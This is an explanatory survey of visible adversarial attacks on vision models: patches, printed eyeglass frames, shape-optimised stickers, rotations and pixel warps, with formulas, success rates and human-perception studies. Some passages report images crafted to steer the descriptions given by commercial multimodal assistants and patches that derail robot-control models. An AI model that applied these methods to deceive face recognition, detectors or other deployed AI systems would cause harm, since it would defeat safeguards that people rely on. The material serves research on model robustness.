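# Visible adversarial attacks: patches, deformations, and how human and machine attention differ

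## What makes an adversarial attack visible?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In computer vision, the input is usually a photograph, and the model is often a classifier, which gives one label to the whole picture, whereas a detector finds and labels each object in it. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns changes too faint for anyone to see. In a visible attack, a person can see the change, but the line between visible and invisible attacks is harder to draw than the names suggest.

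An attacker can change a photograph of a dog on a lawn in several ways to make a classifier that had labelled it correctly answer "cat". They could make every pixel very slightly lighter or darker, which covers the picture in faint noise. They could add an adversarial patch, a confined region whose pixels are tuned to change a model's output, such as a small, brightly patterned sticker on the grass beside the dog. Or they could use a deformation, which shifts each part of the picture slightly instead of recolouring it, so that the dog's outline bends. A person would still say "dog" in each case, and would probably see the sticker, might notice the deformation, and would probably miss the noise.

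### From pixels to a label

To a computer, the photograph is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three in a colour picture), often on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A neural network puts this list through many layers of arithmetic, using parameters learned in training, and produces a score for each possible label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls these scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. If the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for fox, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

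Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. A common version, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Here the loss is 0.14, but it would be 2.3 if the probability of "dog" fell to 0.1. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change with each parameter, and then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead leave the parameters alone and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel. If the number is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does.

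Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. Every pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the loss at that pixel. Setting ε to 0.007 changed the label that the attacked network gave to a photograph of a panda. On that network's scale for pixel values, 0.007 is the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

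Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they all push the result the same way. Suppose that a classifier's score for cat minus its score for dog is a weighted sum of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 picture, and that each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the difference grows by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5, enough to overturn a lead of 2 for dog. Random noise of the same strength raises the difference at some pixels and lowers it at others, so it mostly cancels out and would typically shift the total by about 0.05. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. They also tried the attack on a model that is a weighted sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error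 rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes in that test were large (ε was 0.25), though people can still read the altered digits easily.

All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and may only be able to submit pictures and see the answers. The attacker can instead train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the success of an attack on a model it was not made for. Models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Attacks also transfer to current commercial systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which altered images, submitted through ordinary browser interfaces, changed the descriptions that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models produced. One picture showed a buckle,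 and the descriptions shifted towards a cat in a bathroom. This was a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong answer, whereas an untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer.

### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers who want an alteration to be "small" need a number for its size. Most use one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. For L2, one squares the change in each pixel, adds the squares up and takes the square root. L-infinity is the largest change in any single pixel. On a grey 100 × 100 picture they come out like this:

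| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel lighter or darker by 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 10 × 10 sticker that changes each pixel under it by 0.8 | 100 | 8 | 0.8 |
| A white 50 × 50 square on black, moved one pixel sideways | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Faint noise over the whole picture and a single flipped pixel have the same L2 size. In the last row, moving the square turns 50 pixels along one edge from white to black and 50 along the other from black to white. A viewer sees the same square, but the shift is a bigger change than the sticker by both L2 and L-infinity. Shifting a photograph full of grass and fur by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value.

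Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the one-pixel shift to argue that these norms are a poor measure of what people see. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) makes the same point about small rotations, and *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) suggests that an ideal measure would stay close to zero when a picture shifts by a few pixels. For *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), researchers scaled, rotated and shifted every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The altered images looked much the same to people, but none fell within the norm limits that such research usually sets. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three norms,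 acknowledge that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

### Kotyan's division and his three claims

A simpler approach is to ask whether a person can see the change at all. Shashank Kotyan of Kyushu University does this in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023), a course project covering attacks published between 2013 and 2020. The survey sorts attacks in eleven ways, one of them by perceivability. A perceivable attack is visible to the naked eye (or plain to another sense) and usually involves a patch, a deformation or some other alteration of the input. A non-perceivable attack usually adds what Kotyan calls "digital dust" to the input, as in the panda picture.

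According to the survey, people tend to focus on the object of interest, whereas machine learning models focus on "the broken pattern", which leads to misclassification. The survey also claims that people notice visible attacks right away and can then correct them, which limits what such attacks can do in the real world.

Kotyan states all three claims in a few lines and neither reports nor cites an experiment there. Later, the survey offers mixed support for the part of the attention claim about machines. It cites a study in which white-box attacks scattered a network's attention away from the object, while black-box attacks either drew attention to the altered part or disrupted attention around it. So only some of the attacks fit the phrase about the broken pattern. As Kotyan describes it, the study covers only networks, which leaves the part about human attention unsupported.

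Marcus Comiter disagrees with the claim about noticing, although Kotyan took the diagrams of visible and invisible attacks from Comiter's policy report for the Belfer Center, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Comiter writes that people are used to ignoring graffiti and wear, so a few pieces of tape on a road sign can be visible and still go unnoticed. People would notice specially made glasses or a logo on a T-shirt, but nobody would suspect an attack. Comiter adds that a large pattern that suits its surroundings may serve an attacker better than a small one.

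### What the attacker is free to do

Depending on the setting, an attack may need to fool people as well as the machine. Gilmer and colleagues therefore sort attacks into five cases by how much freedom the attacker has.

The strictest standard requires an *indistinguishable* perturbation, which means the attacker must alter a given picture so that nobody could tell the result from the original. The panda picture was meant to meet that standard. But when Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to meet it, they found no compelling example. A fainter change might stay undetected for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't produce one can usually use a more noticeable one instead.

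A *content-preserving* perturbation also starts from a given picture, but the attacker can change it in any way that preserves the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. They can crop the video or re-film it from a television screen, and the audience will put up with that because they want to see the fight.

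An attacker can make a *non-suspicious* input from anything, as long as the result looks real to a person. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people banned from a site where cameras check faces against a list and guards watch the entrances. The guards do not know every banned face, so a disguise has to defeat the cameras and look to the guards like an ordinary, uncovered face. A *content-constrained* input only has to carry its payload. A spam image, for example, can look as strange as the spammer likes if it delivers its advertisement. An *unconstrained* input can be anything, as when a thief tries to get past the face lock on a stolen phone.

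An attacker can use a visible alteration in every case except the one that requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. This matters for Kotyan's claims about noticing and repair, because both assume that someone is looking and objects. The guards at the entrance fit that assumption, but the boxing audience is on the pirate's side and the phone thief has no audience.

### Visibility by degrees

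Even an attentive viewer may overlook a patch or easily notice a warp. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) diagrammed attacks as overlapping regions. The outermost region holds every image that people label one way and a classifier another. A smaller region inside it holds changes that people cannot perceive. Norm-bounded noise and warps lie almost entirely within the smaller region, but patches do not, since they may be plain to see. The regions for noise and warps overlap only partly, so a classifier hardened against one can still fail against the other.

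The diagram is a sketch, and it holds only while the noise and warps are weak. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how often people notice stronger changes, and there was no point on the scales they used where an attack suddenly became visible. They showed online participants an original photograph and an altered version, in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. When the pictures were identical, people still answered "different" 4.1% of the time. When noise could change each pixel by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, the rate was 7%, rising to 11% at 4 steps and 39% at 8. For warps of three increasing strengths, the rate rose similarly, from 8% to 17% to 37%. For the strongest recolouring, it was 75%.

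How often people notice adversarial noise also depends on what they have been told or shown beforehand. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged photographs of birds one at a time. They did poorly on the weakest noise, but detected noise of 4 steps most of the time and noise of 8 steps more than 80% of the time. The last rate is about twice what Laidlaw and colleagues found for noise of the same nominal strength. The two studies used different pictures and questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But part of the gap is probably because the bird viewers had seen examples of the noise and knew to look for it, unlike a driver passing a road sign.

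Patches vary just as much in visibility. An attacker can change a single pixel, an attack that Kotyan's survey also covers, and a viewer could easily miss it. Other patches are stickers that viewers will certainly notice but may take for decoration.

An attack can be visible even if its designer meant it to look natural. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that are supposed to look natural but have no norm limit on how much they change the pixels. Three changed an image's colours and three used diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The 346 participants, who were screened for colour blindness, gave more than 34,000 ratings of how modified the pictures looked. The researchers compared the average ratings for altered and genuine photographs, and none of the six attacks passed as unmodified.

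## How is an adversarial patch made?

An attacker makes a patch by computing the same kind of gradient as for faint noise, but changes only the pixels inside a small region, and can change them by any amount. They repeat the calculation hundreds or thousands of times, adjusting the pattern slightly each time. This is enough to fool a model that receives the patch in an image file. If the patch has to work when printed and seen through a camera, the attacker must also allow for inaccurate colours, blur and changes of angle. Researchers first dealt with several of these problems in work on printed eyeglass frames.

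### Printed eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) used white-box access to attack networks that identify faces in photographs. The goal was either "dodging", where any wrong name would do, or "impersonation", where the network had to give the name of one chosen person.

Sharif and colleagues first tried faint changes across the whole face. These worked every time on a computer and altered each pixel by only 1.7 brightness steps on average. But printing the pattern and scanning it back in shifted each pixel by an average of 22.9 steps, more than enough to mask the attack. They therefore confined the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture and could have much stronger colours.

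Their program drew plain glasses frames on photographs of the wearer, then used gradients to recolour the frames. Because photographs of the same face differ, the program searched for one colouring that worked on a whole set of them. At each step, it also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, because real glasses shift slightly on the face.

The program also had to keep two penalties low. One was total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

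TV(r) = Σ √[(r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))²]

Here r(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. A 10 × 10 checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores about 133, while a square of the same size with a black left half and a white right half scores 10. A camera can easily blur the checkerboard into grey but will record the two halves well, so a pattern with a low score is more likely to reach the network intact. The other penalty, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between that pixel's colour and every colour on a list of printable ones, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any colour on the list.

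Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and the network. The 80% result came from a man who could not dodge one of the networks at all until he wore larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. He was the only person with glasses in that network's training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that any glasses made the network more likely to identify the wearer as him.

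Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six pairings of wearer and target worked in 88% to 100% of photographs, but the other two worked in about 16%. When the researchers counted only matches above a confidence threshold, the success rates for those two fell to zero, and the rate for one of the others fell from 88% to 48%.

### One patch for any picture

Each pair of frames was made for one wearer and sat in one place. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) wanted a sticker that anyone could print and put into any scene. This is a universal attack, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as a single alteration that confuses a model on all or most inputs.

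Brown and colleagues began with an operator, A(p, x, l, t), that pastes a patch into a picture. It takes the patch p and applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. It then places the result at location l in the picture x, replacing whatever was there. All of this is arithmetic on pixel values, so a program can trace the gradient from the classifier's output back to each pixel of the patch. The best patch is the one that satisfies

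p̂ = arg max over p of E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, such as "toaster", and E is an average over many pictures, locations and transformations. No program can try every combination. Instead, it draws some at random for each step, works out how the patch should change to make "toaster" more probable in those, and adjusts the patch accordingly.

Each average makes the patch more widely usable:

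- Averaging over pictures stops the patch from depending on a particular background, so the attacker need not know what else will be in the scene.
- Averaging over locations lets the patch work wherever it ends up in the frame.
- Averaging over transformations lets it work when someone tilts it or stands further away.

The logarithm also affects which patch scores higher, because one near-total failure lowers the average logarithm more than several moderate results do. Suppose that patch A gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 when upright but 0.01 when tilted, while patch B gives 0.4 in both positions. Patch A has the higher average probability, 0.5 against 0.4, but patch B has the higher average logarithm, −0.92 against −2.31.

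The average over transformations comes from expectation over transformation, a method Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Earlier adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved or turned, so they sampled such changes during every step of the optimisation. They also measured the size of an alteration after the transformation, so any limit applied to the image the model would receive rather than to the original file. The method prepares an attack only for the kinds of change the attacker samples. Brown and colleagues' printed sticker worked best within 20 degrees of upright.

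The researchers tested their patches on five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They optimised one patch on all five models together and others on a single model. For a black-box test, they made a patch using four of the models and attacked the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places on 400 test pictures. As a control they used an ordinary picture of a toaster, because a classifier might reasonably answer "toaster" when a picture contains one. The ordinary toaster picture was far less effective than the patches.

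A patch's success depended heavily on its size. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the white-box results as about 90% success for a patch covering 10% of the picture. Brown and colleagues also disguised some patches by keeping them close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting them into the shape of a peace sign. According to *LaVAN*, a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the picture to achieve similar success.

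Brown and colleagues then printed a patch on a standard colour printer. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the VGG16 classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, it labelled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. But VGG16 was one of the five models used to make the patch. On Demitasse, a third-party phone app for recognising objects, the patch had some effect only if it filled a large part of the picture. They had not restricted the patch to printable colours, which they think may partly explain the weak result.

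### A patch for one picture

A patch can be much smaller if it only has to work on one picture. Karmon and colleagues confined their noise to a 42 × 42 pixel square, about 2% of a 299 × 299 picture, and put it near a corner so that it would not cover the main object. Their program both raised the score of the target label and lowered the score of the original one. The network, Inception v3, gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in about three-quarters of cases, and gave a wrong label, either the target or another, in 98%.

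Moving one of these patches by a single pixel returned the network to its original answer with high confidence. A patch also failed in another picture unless it was copied with a wide border of the original picture. The noise could take values outside the range an image file can store, so nobody could have displayed or printed it accurately.

Karmon and colleagues then made a universal version by choosing a random picture and location at each step, much as Brown and colleagues had done. With ordinary pixel values, these patches produced the target label in 74.1% of attempts on new pictures. They still covered only 2% of the picture, but each had to fool only one network and was not rotated, resized or printed. Success also depended on the target label. On pictures of bananas, the "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and the "volcano" patch 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball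 has a distinctive local texture that fits in a small square, whereas a volcano depends more on its overall shape.

### Hiding an object from a detector

A classifier outputs one label, so an attacker can replace "banana" with "toaster". A detector can report both objects, and Brown and colleagues expected that their patch would make it find a toaster at the sticker and leave the other detections unchanged. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker therefore has to suppress that object's detection.

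Many detectors score a large number of candidate boxes in each picture. One number, the objectness score, estimates the probability that a box contains an object at all, and others estimate which kind of object it is. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, attacked a person detector by minimising its highest objectness score:

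L = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose three boxes around a person score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the detector reports any box above 0.5. The attack succeeds only when no box remains above that threshold. Because the program minimizes the highest score, it lowers the 0.9 first, and then the 0.7 once that becomes the highest. Lowering only the 0.2 would not hide the person, because the detector would still report the other two boxes.

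There are other ways to write this goal. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studies patches on vehicle roofs seen from the air. It averages the model's response over the whole vehicle, ignoring any part where the response is already low enough. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses class scores as well as objectness scores, and adds the same smoothness and printability penalties that Sharif and colleagues used for their glasses.

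Bagley and colleagues measured the effect on YOLOv2, an older detector, using average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. They counted the detector's own detections on clean pictures as correct, so its score started at 100. A patch of random noise lowered the score to 92, and their best optimised patch lowered it to 16. The same patch did less damage to detectors it was not made for. DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 51, though random noise alone lowered its score to 78. Faster R-CNN scored 71, and the largest version of YOLOv5 scored 78.

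### Changing the outline as well

In all these attacks, the researchers fixed the outline of the patch and optimised its colours. *Shape Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) optimised both. It formed the outline by joining the ends of rays that run out from a central point, like the spokes of a wheel. Lengthening or shortening a ray moves that part of the edge.

A pixel is either inside the outline (1) or outside it (0), and this sudden jump gives no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the jump with a very steep slope. For each pixel, they divided its distance from the centre by the distance to the edge in the same direction. A pixel at 95% of the distance to the edge has a value of almost 1, one at 99% has a value of 0.88, and one just beyond the edge, at 101%, has a value of 0.12. The program can then calculate how a small change in each ray would affect the classifier's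 output. It adjusts the rays and colours together, with a penalty if the patch grows beyond a set area, and makes the edge sharp again before the final colour adjustments.

The gain was largest for tiny patches. With an area limit of about 0.5% of the picture, the deformable patch made the ResNet-152 classifier mislabel 52.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Fixed-shape patches succeeded on 43.5% to 44.8%, even though they were slightly larger. At a 3% limit, almost every attack worked and the deformable patch had little advantage. These attacks were untargeted, white-box and made separately for each picture. Forcing the classifier to choose the label it had ranked least likely was much harder. This worked 9% of the time at a limit of about 1%, and 90% of the time at about 7%.

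To test shape by itself, Chen and colleagues made patches that were plain white. With a limit of 3%, a white square caused errors on 1.3% of pictures and a white circle on 3.3%, but a white patch with an optimised outline caused errors on 23.6%. Filling in the hollows of that outline more than doubled the patch's area but lowered the error rate to 5%, so the outline's effect did not come simply from covering more of the picture.

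Chen and colleagues also printed patches and placed them beside everyday objects such as envelopes and pens. The classifier was wrong on 16% of the 50 photographs with no patch, 34% with a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method, 44% with another fixed-outline patch, and 60% with the deformable patch. When the camera moved 30 degrees to the side, the error rate for the deformable patch fell to 40% in one direction and 44% in the other, which they attribute to the change in the patch's apparent shape.

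### What printing and distance remove

Printing a patch can remove much of its effect, even with a good printer. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, and tested them on two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with patches added digitally. When the researchers printed the same patches on an industrial machine and attached them to the objects, average confidence was 0.90.

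They found that 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. That figure overstates the change because it counts even the smallest difference. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under steady conditions, 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. The largest change in any pixel is more informative, averaging 221 of the 255 brightness steps for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs. Biton and colleagues avoided the loss by optimising a pattern while a projector displayed it on the object and a camera recorded the result. This method could hide objects completely, but it needed careful setup and worked better on pale surfaces.

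To measure the loss of colour, Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours that researchers commonly assume to be available. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid. To test whether limiting a patch to those duller colours weakens it, they made two kinds of patch with identical settings apart from the palette. They then subtracted the success rate of an ordinary design of the same size from that of each patch.

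The effect of the printable palette depended on the model. It strengthened the attack on three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture, by up to 12 percentage points. It weakened the attack on two of four detectors and on a segmentation model that takes written prompts. In further tests, attacks using palettes with the same number of colours, equally light and equally vivid, succeeded between 3.5% and 13.6% of the time, depending on the hues. The particular colours a printer offers seem to matter more than how vivid they are.

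With the patch made from the full palette on the roof, the YOLOv8n detector missed 6.3% of the vehicles that it had previously found. It also missed 3.7% with the ordinary design there as a control, so more than half of the apparent success came from putting any object on the roof. The difference of 2.6 points was the best result against any of the detectors.

A patch loses fine detail when it is photographed from a distance. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a patch two metres wide had 256 coloured cells along each side. Each pixel of the aerial image covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the patch was only about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel spanned around seven cells in each direction. The camera averages the cells within a pixel, so a fine black-and-white checkerboard would come out grey. An attacker can allow for this by blurring the patch during optimisation, as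 Shrestha and colleagues did, or by building it from larger areas of uniform colour, as Bagley and colleagues did.

Neither approach solved the problem. Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of two to nine metres. The patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved away, though the results were erratic. In this setting, the patches worked so poorly against detectors they were not made for that the researchers did not report those results.

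Shrestha and colleagues attached printed decals to model vehicles and had no successes in 21 attempts. A test this small can miss an attack that works occasionally. If the true success rate were 13.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of 21 failures in a row. They used 13.3% as the upper limit for the true rate, so the test could not rule out the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted.

### How newer models fare

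The classifiers that Brown and colleagues attacked are about a decade old, and their success rates do not carry over to newer models. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, offer a more recent comparison. They made ten patches, each aimed at a different label and covering about 5% of the picture, using three early networks. They then tried the patches on 127 models, with 5,000 pictures for each patch. Some of these models had undergone adversarial training, which means that their training data included adversarial examples. Four of the results show the range:

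| Model | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Gave the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| A ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| A model trained on far more data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The patches rarely produced the attacker's chosen label on networks other than the original three, but they still caused many errors. The model trained on far more data lost the least accuracy. This is a mild test because nobody had optimised the patches against these models, and an attacker with white-box access would do better.

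White-box tests on newer designs give much higher success rates. Vision transformers cut a picture into a grid of squares and use self-attention to decide how much each square draws on the others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, patches limited to about 0.5% of the picture fooled one of these models 56.9% of the time, slightly more often than ResNet-152. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made patches for four such models that they had adapted to tell people from other things. The models missed between 40% and 99.97% of the people, and the most recent, DINOv3, missed 65%. But the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture and were placed at random, so they could hide much of the person as well as mislead the model. The model that missed 40% was pre-trained on a larger dataset than an otherwise similar model that missed 66%. That fits Pintor and colleagues'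 result for models trained on more data, though it is only one comparison.

Patches also affect models that control robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers made a universal patch using OpenVLA-7B and applied it to a related model, OpenVLA-oft. In simulation, the patch cut the share of tasks completed from 98.25% to 5.75%. In the paper's physical setting, the robot still completed 40.25% of its tasks, compared with 65% to 91% under patches made by earlier methods.

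## How do warped, rotated or oddly posed objects fool a model?

The simplest deformations rotate or shift the whole image, and an attacker can find one that fools the model without knowing anything about its internals. More elaborate attacks bend outlines by a fraction of a pixel or rotate the object itself in three dimensions.

### Turning and shifting a picture

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated each picture by an angle θ about its centre, then shifted it by δu pixels across and δv pixels down. A pixel at column u and row v, counted from the centre, moves to column u′ and row v′:

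u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating an image by 30 degrees about its centre moves the pixel at (10, 0), ten columns to the right of the centre, to (8.66, 5). Shifting the image three columns to the right then moves that pixel to (11.66, 5). There is no column 11.66, so the program has to blend neighbouring pixels to draw the new image.

The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They compared three ways of searching within those limits for a position that would cause an error. The grid search tried 775 versions of each picture, combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. "Worst of 10" tried ten random positions. The gradient search started at a random position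 and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers under each search and under a single random change.

| Pictures | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 80% | 73% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 63% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

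On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did no better than one random change. Gradient searches work well with faint noise because most peaks in the loss that they can reach are about equally high. But as a picture turns, the loss rises and falls many times, and many of the peaks are low. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 4 degrees, where the model's label stays correct, and a high one at 16 degrees, where the label changes. A gradient search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to the low peak and stays there, since any small step away would lower the loss. The grid search tries 16 degrees regardless. On MNIST, the loss has fewer low peaks but has wide flat stretches where the gradient gives no useful direction.

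A grid search is practical here because the attacker chooses only three numbers. For noise on a picture of 10,000 pixels, even two options per pixel would give 2^10,000 possible pictures. The grid search and the ten random tries also need only the model's outputs, so both work as black-box attacks.

Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, so a classifier might fail simply because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a black canvas with room for every rotation and trained new models on the padded pictures. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 74% to 15% at the worst positions in the grid.

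Adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data raised worst-case accuracy to 96% on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached only 33%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped by ten points. Trying ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture, then training on the one with the highest loss, worked better. This took about six times as long but raised worst-case accuracy to 97% on MNIST, 69% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet.

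The researchers also had the classifier label several slightly turned and shifted copies of each picture and return the most common answer. For most pictures, only a small share of positions cause an error, so the classifier may correctly label a copy turned a few degrees further. Voting combined with worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is still 20 points below an ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

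### Warps that viewers can barely see

Rotation moves every pixel by the same rule, whereas stAdv, the attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), lets each pixel move separately. It gives every pixel in the new image a flow vector (Δu, Δv) that points to the location in the original that supplies its value. Together, these vectors form the flow field.

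The place usually falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four surrounding pixels that gives nearer ones more weight:

new value = Σ x(q) · (1 − |u − u(q)|) · (1 − |v − v(q)|)

Here (u, v) is where the vector points, and q runs over the four neighbours. Suppose the vector points to column 10.3, row 5.6. The two neighbours in column 10 get weights of 0.28 and 0.42, and the two in column 11 get 0.12 and 0.18. If column 10 is black (0) and column 11 is white (1), the new value is 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. Fetching from exactly column 10 would have given 0, so a shift of 0.3 pixels changed the brightness by 30% of the full range. In an area of even colour, all four neighbours match and the same shift changes nothing. This explains why the largest flows in the examples tend to lie along the outlines of objects.

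As with a patch, the program can trace a gradient from the classifier's scores back to every flow vector. It then looks for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term measures how far the target label's score lags behind the highest other score, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. The second is a smoothness penalty, with τ setting its weight:

L_flow(f) = Σ √[(Δu(p) − Δu(q))² + (Δv(p) − Δv(q))²]

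The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. If both move half a pixel to the right, the pair adds nothing. If one moves half a pixel right and the other half a pixel left, the pair adds 1. A whole region can therefore slide with little penalty, but pulling its pixels apart adds a large one. The penalty on the printed eyeglass frames worked the same way, but it was based on differences in colour rather than movement.

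In white-box tests, these warps produced the attacker's chosen label at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST and 98.8% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 online participants pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one warped and one original, for two seconds and then asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped one 47% of the time (with a margin of about two points), while guessing would give 50%. If viewers guessed whenever they didn't spot the warp, they spotted it in about 6% of trials. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed strong warps more often, so a warp's visibility depends on its strength and on the question viewers are asked.

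Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, reached similar results with a different calculation. At each step, the program takes the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, a number that starts below zero. It works out how fast this gap would close as each pixel moved, then calculates the smallest set of movements that should close it:

τ = −g · d / Σd²

Here τ is the set of movements (not the weight in stAdv), g is the gap and d lists the rates. If g is −2 and only two movements are possible, with rates of 3 and 1, the squares of the rates add up to 10. The movements are then 2 × 3/10 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, and they raise the score difference by 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. A real network does not respond linearly, so the program warps the picture, recalculates and repeats until the label changes. On ImageNet this took about four rounds.

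Alaifari and colleagues counted a warping attack as successful only if no part of the picture moved more than three pixels. Among pictures the model had originally labelled correctly, the attack succeeded on 98.9% for Inception v3 and 99.8% for ResNet-101. The largest shift in each picture averaged about 0.6 of a pixel. Yet the largest brightness change averaged about 0.2 of the full range, about 25 times a common limit for faint noise on ImageNet. Alaifari and colleagues describe the warped photographs as not visibly different from the originals.

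Some target labels require more movement than others. Getting the classifier to label one handwritten 9 as a "4" required moving parts of the image by up to 0.57 pixels, while getting it to label the same digit as a "1" required up to 2.53 pixels. Smoother flow fields also require larger movements. When the researchers blurred the field heavily, the average largest movement on Inception v3 roughly doubled and the success rate fell to 68%.

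Kotyan's survey associates deformations with perceivable attacks, but many of these warps would not pass its naked-eye test.

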